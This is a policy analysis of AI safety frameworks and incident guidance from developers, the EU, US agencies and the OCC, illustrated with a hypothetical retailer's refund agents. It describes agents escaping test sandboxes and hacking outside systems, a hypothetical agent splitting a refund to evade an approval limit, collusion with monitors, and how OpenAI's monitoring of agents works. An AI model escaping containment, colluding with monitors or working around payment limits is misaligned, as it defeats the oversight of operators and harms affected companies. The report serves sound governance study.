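OpenAI requires a report on misalignment safeguards for a model with long-range autonomy only if the model has also reached High or Critical in a tracked area. Misalignment is the risk that the model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. A model that could run a shop for a month unsupervised, but had no special ability in hacking, biology or AI research, would not need that report.

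Google has a lower type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then reassesses the risk periodically and may add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning in high-risk uses.

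An earlier version of Anthropic's policy tested autonomy with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. By February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below its AI research threshold, but it said that ruling out with confidence that the model had crossed it "is becoming increasingly difficult" and that it relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

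Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which now centres on a roadmap of safety goals and on Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all its deployed models and may go to external reviewers. This is sensible when test results are no longer clear, but a written judgement about risk is harder for outsiders to check than a pass or fail on a fixed set of tasks.

### Testing with tools attached

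A model that only answers questions may look much weaker than the same model inside an agent. OpenAI therefore tests with the highest-capability settings, with a version of the model that rarely refuses, and with the "best presently-available scaffolds". A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In its biological tests, for example, OpenAI checks whether a model can work directly with tools, such as those for ordering materials online.

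Google likewise seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" so that it can assess the systems people are likely to build. (Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while answering.)

These tests can still underestimate a model's capabilities. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it considered the resulting risk low.

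The developers design these tests to approximate what a determined attacker could get the model to do. The tests would show whether the model could break into the retailer's bank, but not whether it splits a $450 claim into three $150 payments, because splitting a claim takes no unusual ability.

The rules on when to retest have the same limit. OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold that its existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include major new features on an existing model and "any agentic system (including significant agents deployed only internally)" that substantially advances the capability frontier. Google repeats its full assessment when a new version is materially more capable and the change could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. An update that made the support agent more generous with refunds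 would probably meet neither test, even though it could cost the retailer thousands of dollars a week.

### Agents inside the developer's own company

Developers also deploy their own models. Before the public can use a model, their staff use agents built on it to write code and run experiments, often with access to valuable systems.

Google requires misuse risk to be acceptable only before external deployment, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address misuse by its own employees. For AI research and misalignment risks, it also requires a review before "high-risk internal deployments". The requirement for deployment safeguards does not cover further development of the model in either case, although Google's security measures for the weights still apply.

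OpenAI goes further, requiring safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model at the High cyber threshold. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

OpenAI extended its monitoring in August, after its models broke out of a test environment. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that monitoring had not previously covered every training run and test that used tools. It now covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol, and any use of Astra with tools.

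Automated detectors monitor the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did with its tools. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the likely violation involves a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

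In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards by stage. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests alignment and monitors closely during internal deployment, and protects against misuse and misalignment at scale during external deployment. These stages are a classification by use, much like those for deployers. OpenAI also wants developers to document the safety of each frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify such practices.

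### Many copies working together

A developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. Neither OpenAI nor Google has a threshold for what interacting copies could do as a group, and none appears in Anthropic's log of changes.

OpenAI comes closest with a research category called Undermining Safeguards, which includes a model "colluding with oversight models". This would cover a support agent and a monitoring model that colluded to let bad refunds through, if testing revealed the behaviour. If OpenAI found such a tendency in a model with High or Critical capabilities, its safeguards would have to withstand it.

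Google expects faster AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It therefore concludes that a thief who stole only the weights would gain less, so the most expensive security protections aren't yet justified. It doesn't recommend testing how the models in such a system affect one another.

For deliberate attacks, the gap is smaller than it looks. A good scaffold can run several copies of a model, so a test that uses such a scaffold would measure some of what a group can do. But the tests would miss most of the failures that Hammond and colleagues describe, such as two agents paying the same refund, because the tests measure capabilities and these failures are mistakes.

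### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft took a different approach by publishing a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which sets rules for how its models should behave. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

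That last rule would apply to the refund system. If the retailer's software blocked a $450 payment, a model that followed the code should report the failure and leave the claim to an employee instead of trying three smaller payments. The rule applies however capable the model is, so it is more useful to an ordinary deployer than a threshold for cyberattacks.

However, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, so the retailer would still need to enforce the limit in its payment software.

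### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed.

The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Developers have to write a safety framework and assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. These risks overlap heavily with those covered by the companies' own frameworks.

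The code covers a model's surroundings more fully. Its list of possible sources of risk includes a model's access to tools (including other AI models), the level of human oversight, and a tendency to collude with other AI systems. A developer that follows the code should therefore consider interacting agents, though it sets no threshold for them. The code also limits the assessment to large-scale harm, which excludes the retailer's overpayments.

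The Commission's powers give developers a reason to take the code seriously. Since August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

### Early access for the US government

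The United States has a voluntary arrangement based on cyber ability alone. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order tells federal agencies to design a framework with three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
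2. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The two sides can choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure get the model early and can strengthen their defences.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials and using classified tests. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

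The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model" and gave the agencies until August 1 to do so. It warns of gaps if large developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Holding so much sensitive information in government systems could also attract attackers.

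Keeping tests secret makes sense when they reveal how to attack computer networks, but a deployer may then not learn why a model qualified. The retailer would also learn very little about refunds from the label. An agent on an older, uncovered model could have unlimited access to the company's bank account, while an agent on a covered model might only answer questions about opening hours.

### Who decides that a threshold has been reached

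In all three frameworks, the developer makes most of the important judgements itself. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends what to do and the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new lower thresholds but calls the governance section thin and finds little external accountability. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

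Competitors' models can also affect how developers apply their frameworks. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google considers what other public models can do when deciding how much risk is acceptable. The reasoning is that withholding a model achieves little if an equivalent one is already available, but these provisions allow one careless company to weaken the others' standards.

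The essay *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is too permissive and that nobody can properly measure it. One indicator for the threshold is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company could confirm this only after the acceleration had been under way for months. The essay proposes halting when an independent body finds that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two months. This threshold would be clearer, but testers would need many two-month tasks, which are expensive to create and to check against human work.

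### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how a developer applies its own framework comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR examined this conclusion in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

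METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

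A framework built on capability has a serious weakness. If the case for a model's safety rests mainly on its limited abilities, that case weakens as the model improves. In its next review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, and said separately that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

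METR's estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because the threshold concerns overall capabilities compared with 2018 to 2024, while METR measured well-specified tasks against a later period. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its general rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

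The reviews show that outside scrutiny can add a lot, since METR saw internal data and publicly disagreed with Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up, so readers have to trust METR's account of it. Two reviews of one company also can't show how well OpenAI or Google applies its framework.

### What agent developers disclose

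Many companies that sell agents don't train the underlying model. For the 30 chat assistants, browser agents and business platforms in their AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues also looked for public information on safety:

| Finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Agents with no published results from internal safety tests | 25 of 30 |
| Agents with no public information on testing by an outside party | 23 of 30 |
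| Highly autonomous agents with any published safety evaluation of the agent itself | 4 of 13 |

The sample includes only prominent products, so the findings may not hold for every agent on the market. Companies with no published results may also have run tests. But a retailer choosing a finished refund agent has to rely on what the vendor publishes or will provide on request, and for most of these products the published information would not be enough.

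The third finding matters most here. A developer can test its model thoroughly under its own framework, and a vendor can then add memory, tools and new instructions without publishing anything about the resulting product. The model's safety report is still accurate, but it describes only one part of that product.

### Powerful models and wide permissions

A clear advantage of capability thresholds is that they can work before anyone deploys the model. A hospital, a bank and a retailer that rent the same model can't each test whether it helps people build a biological weapon. The developer can run that test once and add safeguards for everyone. If it waited to see how customers used the model, it might learn of the danger only from an attack.

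A model's capability also affects whether a deployer's permissions actually restrict an agent. Singapore's framework relies on limiting what an agent can reach, which works only if the agent can't get around the limits. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, in later tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised outside systems that nobody had told them to target.

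However, an ordinary model can do a lot of damage with the access its owner gives it. The payment agent is already allowed to send money, so even with a model well below every threshold, it could overpay customers for weeks without breaking into anything.

Such errors could also spread widely when many companies rent the same model. If 10,000 retailers of the same size ran similar agents, and one update caused each to overpay by 10%, together they would lose about $6 billion a year. That is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and each retailer would see only its own loss of $12,000 a week.

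Lowering the thresholds until they covered refunds would not help much. The developer would have to assess many uses it knows little about, and the result would still depend on permissions that the retailer sets. A better division of work is for developers to test for dangerous abilities and tell their customers what they found, and for deployers to limit and test the actions of their own systems. OpenAI now recommends a similar division for security, in which governments would require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control.

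The retailer could use the developer's findings in its own assessment. If the host announced that a new model had reached a higher cyber threshold, the retailer should check whether the support agent could reach the software that enforces the $200 limit, or the credentials for changing it. That access might not have been a concern with the previous model.

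## Guidance issued after the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and got into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI's models had reduced safeguards at the time, and nobody had told them to target the systems they compromised. Because these were tests, most guidance for deployers would not have applied.

OpenAI extended its monitoring in August and later began rewriting its safety framework. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Some lawyers argue that such testing falls under a research exemption in EU law. Reuters (December 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations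 as early as that month.

That autumn, US agencies issued voluntary guidance for companies that train and test agents, and a document that helps bank examiners assess agents in ordinary business use.

### Who the Key Practices are for

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary key practices for handling incidents in which AI systems do not act as intended or authorised. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reports that the practices focus particularly on models not yet released and models with reduced safeguards.

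The guidance mentions deployers in one sentence: the practices "may also apply to deployers of such SI agents". The word "such" limits this to deployers of the kind of agent the guidance describes. The retailer in the running example is probably outside the intended audience, because paying a refund takes only a few steps and an employee approves the large ones. A company that leaves a programming agent running all weekend might be included.

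The practices mainly cover events that the agencies call control incidents. A control incident can involve "one or more" agents, and one agent system can include several sub-agents. A failure that the support and payment agents caused together would therefore count as a control incident, even if each had done its own job correctly.

### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

In a control incident, an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". These measures are the ones the operator set to define the agent's task or keep people in charge of the agent. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

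The agencies say the AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident, whereas a computer system or information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network on its own initiative. But a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include operating machinery without authorisation, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised financial transactions.

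There is also a category for near-misses, which are events that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but did not. The refund system could produce all of these:

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The support agent splits a $450 claim into three payments of $150, though nobody told it to | Yes, if the action is significant | Perhaps, if the approval limit is part of a security policy |
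| A customer's message tricks the agent into splitting the claim | No, because an attacker directed it | Probably |
| While looking for proof of delivery, the agent breaks into a courier's system | Yes | Yes |
| The agent tries to split the claim, but the payment software blocks it | Near-miss | Probably not |
| A model update makes the agent too generous, but every refund is within its limit | Probably not | Probably not |

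The first row fills the gap in federal definitions that Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out to NIST earlier in the year. The gap in the last row remains. An overgenerous agent could cost the retailer more than a split claim would, without getting around any control.

The events in the first two rows could look identical in the payment records. To tell them apart, staff would have to read the customer's messages and work out whether any influenced the agent, which might take days. The retailer should halt payments in either case and classify the event later.

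It would also have to decide what "significant" means. The agencies say severity depends on factors such as what the agent did and how badly it affected systems inside or outside the organisation, and that some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity, but they leave severity scores for future work. Until a common scale exists, one company could record a split claim as an incident while another could dismiss it as an error.

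### Ten practices in five stages

The practices follow the order in which an organisation would normally deal with an incident:

| Stage | Key practices | What the retailer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Enforce the refund limit in software and rehearse a shutdown |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Check and secure the monitors | Track total refunds on each claim, and test the alert with a fake case |
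| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Save the agents' messages and halt payments |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Confirm that the limit works before switching payments back on |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly | Tell the customers, the bank or the courier, depending on whom the incident affected |

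Much of this is established cybersecurity practice, and the agencies link individual measures to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. They add that agents are less predictable than ordinary software and can act on their own. Organisations should therefore design their security expecting agents to "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses. For example, a retailer might have left an old administrator account open for years without any employee thinking to use it, but an agent might use it to finish a task.

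None of the ten practices is specifically about multi-agent systems, but one preparation measure aims to prevent agents from coordinating without authorisation. That would help against collusion, but it would help less when agents misunderstand each other over approved channels, which was a common kind of failure in the research on multi-agent systems.

The advice on staff readiness is the easiest part for a deployer to borrow. An organisation following it sets criteria for recognising incidents and near-misses, scores their severity, runs drills, gives outsiders a way to report problems, and works with external auditors and evaluators.

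In a simple drill, the retailer's manager could announce on a quiet morning that the payment agent is paying every claim twice, then time how long staff take to stop it. The system normally pays about $54,000 a week in small refunds, or roughly $320 an hour. If staff take four hours to stop it, it pays out about $1,300 in that time. If the fault starts on a Friday evening and nobody has authority to act until Monday morning, 60 hours later, it pays out about $19,000. Paying every claim twice would double both figures.

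### The organisations harmed

Companies whose systems an agent enters during a test have had no say in that test. Parnes (2026) objects that NIST's playbook leaves these companies "dangerously exposed" (*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*).

The agencies' guidance also covers affected companies. Under practice 2, an organisation should prepare before an incident to receive reports and information from affected third parties. Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties, and practice 9 is to notify the government. Reporting is the last of the five stages, but the agencies want organisations to consult all ten practices throughout an incident, so a developer shouldn't wait until it has finished its own recovery to contact those it has harmed.

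The objection is stronger when applied to what an affected company can insist on. Suppose a developer's agent gets into a parcel company's computers during a test. The parcel company needs to know which records the agent read or changed and whether anyone still has access. The developer has the best evidence, because it can see what the agent did at each step. Under a voluntary practice the developer ought to share that evidence, but the parcel company can't demand it. Data-breach laws or a contract might give the parcel company a right to some of the information, but it may have no contract with the developer, since neither chose to deal with the other.

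A reporting channel also works only if the parcel company knows whom to contact, and to that company the agent's activity may look like any other break-in. Notifying the government could help, because an agency that heard from both companies could connect the two reports.

The practices are also advice for the company that runs the agent, so the parcel company would have to fall back on general guidance about cyberattacks, which usually assumes a hostile attacker. That may lead it to search for a criminal when calling the developer would answer most of its questions.

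### What NIST's workshop found missing

NIST began collecting views on AI incidents before OpenAI extended its monitoring. In response to a federal directive, it held a workshop on May 14 with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. It published its report on the workshop, IR 8621, on November 2.

The workshop had a wider scope than the Key Practices. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the notice announcing the report, the workshop covered cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. All five events in the refund table would fall within that scope, including the overgenerous update, which is a malfunction.

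NIST names several areas for future work:

- updating its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, including SP 800-61
- new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents
- monitoring and collecting evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- clarifying who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users

The Key Practices, published in October, already cover parts of this list for developers. But they draw on the current edition of SP 800-61, which NIST wants to update, so they may need to change too.

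The last item matters most to a company that rents its model, because the company and its host each hold only part of the evidence. The Key Practices tell an organisation to collect evidence, but a retailer can't collect what its host won't release. NIST's list also gives Parnes some support, since it still includes sharing information and coordinating responses.

### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

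The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises US national banks. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of November 4, introduced a framework to help OCC examiners evaluate how banks use AI in their normal business, including payments, fraud detection and customer service. The retailer's three agents do these jobs too.

The OCC bases its approach on what would happen if a system failed or somebody misused it, rather than on the system's technical sophistication. A bank may classify its uses of AI by their potential consequences, how much agency it has transferred to the system, and the degree of human oversight. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

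This is almost the reverse of a capability threshold in a developer's safety framework, because a more powerful model would not by itself raise the classification. A bank would still have to consider whether the model could get around the existing controls.

The framework has 16 components, grouped under six headings:

| Heading | Question for the examiner |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What may the system do? |
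| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong? |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system, and who answers for it? |
| Resilience | Can the bank contain a failure and keep operating? |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work? |

No component is specifically about multi-agent systems. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors a bank could consider when classifying a system, including "interdependencies", reversibility, financial impact, data sensitivity and the scope of the system's permissions. Under the first, a bank could record that its agents rely on one another, much as it would under Singapore's framework. A separate component covers outside suppliers and applies to any type of system.

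The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. An agent that wrongly approves a loan adds to the bank's credit risk, and one that pays the wrong person adds to its operational risk. Banks already have staff and limits for both, so an experienced payments manager will look at the payment agent. A fault in one shared model, though, could show up as a small problem in several departments, and the bank might never add them together. The OCC suggests its framework can help banks trace how AI affects different risks, but it doesn't require them to produce a total.

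### Guidance for the examiner

The OCC wrote its framework for its own examiners, and banks can't decline to be examined. The framework is therefore supervisory guidance, which has a different kind of influence from NIST's framework, written for organisations to use voluntarily.

The OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards, and the agency does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Most of the suggestions in Morrison Foerster's summary are things a bank "may" do. But the law firm points out that the framework shows what examiners may consider, which gives a bank expecting an examination a reason to read it.

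Earlier guidance gives banks some reason for caution. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7, which regulators had issued as guidance on model risk, was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That conclusion does not necessarily apply to a document addressed to examiners, but if examiners start asking every bank the same questions, those questions will influence what banks do.

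The article also criticises the gap regulators left in April 2026, when they excluded generative and agentic AI from their new guidance on model risk. The author agreed that the old approach didn't suit language models but objected to removing it without a replacement. The OCC (2026) said at the time that it and the other agencies planned to request information on how banks use AI, including agents. The November framework applies mainly to the systems that the April guidance left out.

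However, state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Two banks with the same refund agents could therefore face different questions depending on who supervises them.

### The refund system at a bank

Suppose a bank under OCC supervision uses the retailer's three agents to refund fees and disputed charges, with the same $200 limit. The OCC's approach includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The table compares the refund system with three simpler or more restricted uses, and the relative ratings are illustrative:

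| Use of AI | Sophistication | Consequences of failure | Agency transferred | Human oversight | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An advanced model drafts internal memos | High | Usually small | Little | An employee edits every memo | Low |
| The three agents propose refunds, and an employee approves each one | High | Wrong payments or refusals | Some | Approval in advance | Medium |
| The three agents pay refunds of up to $200 alone | High | Wrong payments or refusals | Substantial | Approval above $200, checks on the rest | High |
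| A simple program automatically pays every refund up to $200 | Low | Wrong payments | Complete, within the limit | Checks afterwards | High |

The OCC's own use of AI resembles the first row. The agency prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

Raising the limit to $1,000 would increase both the consequences and the agency transferred. The bank would then have a reason to reconsider the classification, even though the level on the Knight scale would stay the same. Adding a fourth agent that only translated customers' messages might not change the classification.

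A bank would also have to take wrongful refusals more seriously than the retailer does. If its fraud-check agent rejects a valid dispute over a card payment, the bank may have broken consumer law, whereas a retailer that rejects a valid claim for a faulty kettle is left with an unhappy customer. The OCC is clear that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. An employee who approves only large payments would never see the refusals, so the bank would need to check a sample of them.

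The OCC tells examiners to take a bank's size into account. The system pays about $6 million a year in refunds. An error affecting most of those refunds could wipe out much of the year's profit at a community bank earning $8 million, while at a bank earning $8 billion the same refunds equal less than a thousandth of profit. An examiner might reasonably spend a day on the system at the first bank and an hour at the second. But customers who lose money are no better off at the larger bank, so size is a poor guide to the harm done to them.

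The OCC describes two forms of oversight, according to Morrison Foerster. With a human in the loop, a person approves an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to step in. The refund system has a human in the loop for payments above $200. It has a human on the loop for smaller payments only if staff can step in before the money leaves. If a payment leaves within seconds and staff review it the next morning, they can correct an error but can't stop the payment. Holding small refunds for a day would give them time to step in.

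**Monitoring.** The OCC's approach includes tracking both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The system's 900 small refunds a week average $60. If one fraudster collected ten extra refunds of $190 each, the average would rise only to about $61, and a manager would see nothing unusual on a weekly chart. A report listing every customer with more than three refunds would include the fraudster.

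The framework may also affect companies that the OCC doesn't supervise. Its material on resilience covers outside agents that interact with a bank through the bank's channels, as the retailer's payment agent does whenever it instructs the bank to send a customer money. The bank could reasonably ask who controls the agent, how much it may pay and how to stop it, and the retailer would be wise to have answers ready.

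## How quickly the frameworks are revised

The US agencies published their key practices on October 16, 2026, about two months after OpenAI extended its monitoring of agents in tests. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called the practices the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes where developers test models. NIST published its general framework in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, and has not issued a new version since.

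NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offers version 1.0, with a notice that a revision is under way. Most of the other documents are newer or have changed more often. One of them is a list of the top ten security risks for agents from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that companies were already citing that list when they answered NIST's questions about agent security in March 2026.

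| Document | First issue | Later versions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 26, 2023 | None | Version 1.0, under revision |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | July 26, 2024 | None | First edition |
| NIST control overlays | Concept paper, August 14, 2025 | Outline for predictive AI, January 8, 2026 | No draft for agents |
| NIST taxonomy of attacks | January 2024 | March 2025 | New draft of November 9, 2026, open for comment |
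| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | None | First edition |
| Singapore's framework for agents | January 22, 2026 | Version 1.5, May 2026 | Version 1.5 |
| OWASP's top ten risks for agents | December 2025 | None found | Edition for 2026 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Several, including a rewrite in February 2026 | In use |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | OpenAI was rewriting it in September |
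| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Several, up to version 3.1 in 2026 | In use |
| US agencies' key practices | October 16, 2026 | None | Version 1.0 |

Singapore took about four months to issue a second version of its framework. NIST's general framework has gone 46 months without one. NIST published the second edition of its attack taxonomy 14 months after the first, and the new draft about 20 months after that.

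The number of versions is a poor measure of how much a framework has changed. Singapore's framework nearly doubled in length between versions 1.0 and 1.5, while the October 2026 update to NIST's overlay project changed little except the terminology.

Governments can also publish a new document without revising the old one. Australia's cyber security agency did this in May 2026, when it and five partner agencies issued their guide to buying and running agents.

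NIST calls its framework a "living document" and reviews it regularly to decide whether it needs an update. An unsigned online guide, *NIST: Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and AI Risk Management Framework*, gives 2028 as the latest date for a formal review, which could lead to version 2.0. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so ISO/IEC 42001 is also due for review by 2028.

### Revision dates and growth in AI capabilities

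METR, the organisation that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks agents can complete. It times human experts on a set of tasks, tests agents on the same tasks, and estimates each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. METR (2026) reported that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

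If that trend had continued, the growth over any interval would be:

growth = 2^(months elapsed / doubling time)

NIST published its framework 46 months ago. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every seven months, it has doubled about 6.6 times since then, and agents would now be able to complete tasks about 95 times as long.

| Interval | Months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
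| Singapore's framework, version 1.0 to version 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 times |
| NIST's overlay project, concept paper to now | 16 | 5 times |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile, release to now | 28 | 16 times |
| ISO/IEC 42001, release to now | 36 | 35 times |
| NIST's general framework, release to now | 46 | 95 times |

Recent progress has probably been faster than this, since METR's November review found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before at well-specified tasks. Halving the doubling time to three and a half months would square each figure, raising the one for Singapore's framework from 1.5 to 2.2 and the one for NIST's from 95 to about 9,000. The NIST result is unrealistic because it applies a recent pace to the whole period since 2023.

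Over four years, even a small error in the doubling time has a large effect on estimated growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in either direction would put the growth since NIST's framework between 63 and 158 times. The time horizons of individual models were less certain than the doubling time, and rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts.

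### Why the ratio doesn't show how outdated a framework is

It does not follow that NIST's framework is 95 times out of date, or about 60 times as outdated as Singapore's was when version 1.5 appeared.

One problem is that METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. Solving a thousand one-hour problems therefore counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The retailer's refund system works similarly, handling about 1,000 short, separate claims a week. If the longest task a model could complete grew from eight hours to 16, the refunds might hardly change.

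Increasing task length by the same multiple can also add different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily for longer ones. An increase from three minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

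The measurements are also becoming less reliable at the top of the range. METR warns that its current tasks can't support reliable estimates above 16 hours, and it had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

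The larger problem is that some of a framework's provisions go out of date faster than others. NIST's advice to have a way of switching a system off is as sound as it was in 2023, but its examples of AI methods became incomplete within months, once people could connect language models to email and other tools. This new access caused the gap, rather than a longer time horizon.

A framework can also have gaps on the day it comes out, when the formula gives a growth factor of one. Version 1.0 of Singapore's framework left hosted models and the number of agents out of its risk factors.

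The retailer would learn more by listing what has changed in its own system since it last used a framework. If it has added a payment tool, divided the work among three agents and moved to a hosted model, it can check whether the framework covers each change. These yes-or-no answers are cruder than a growth rate, but they show the retailer what to assess next.

### Consultation

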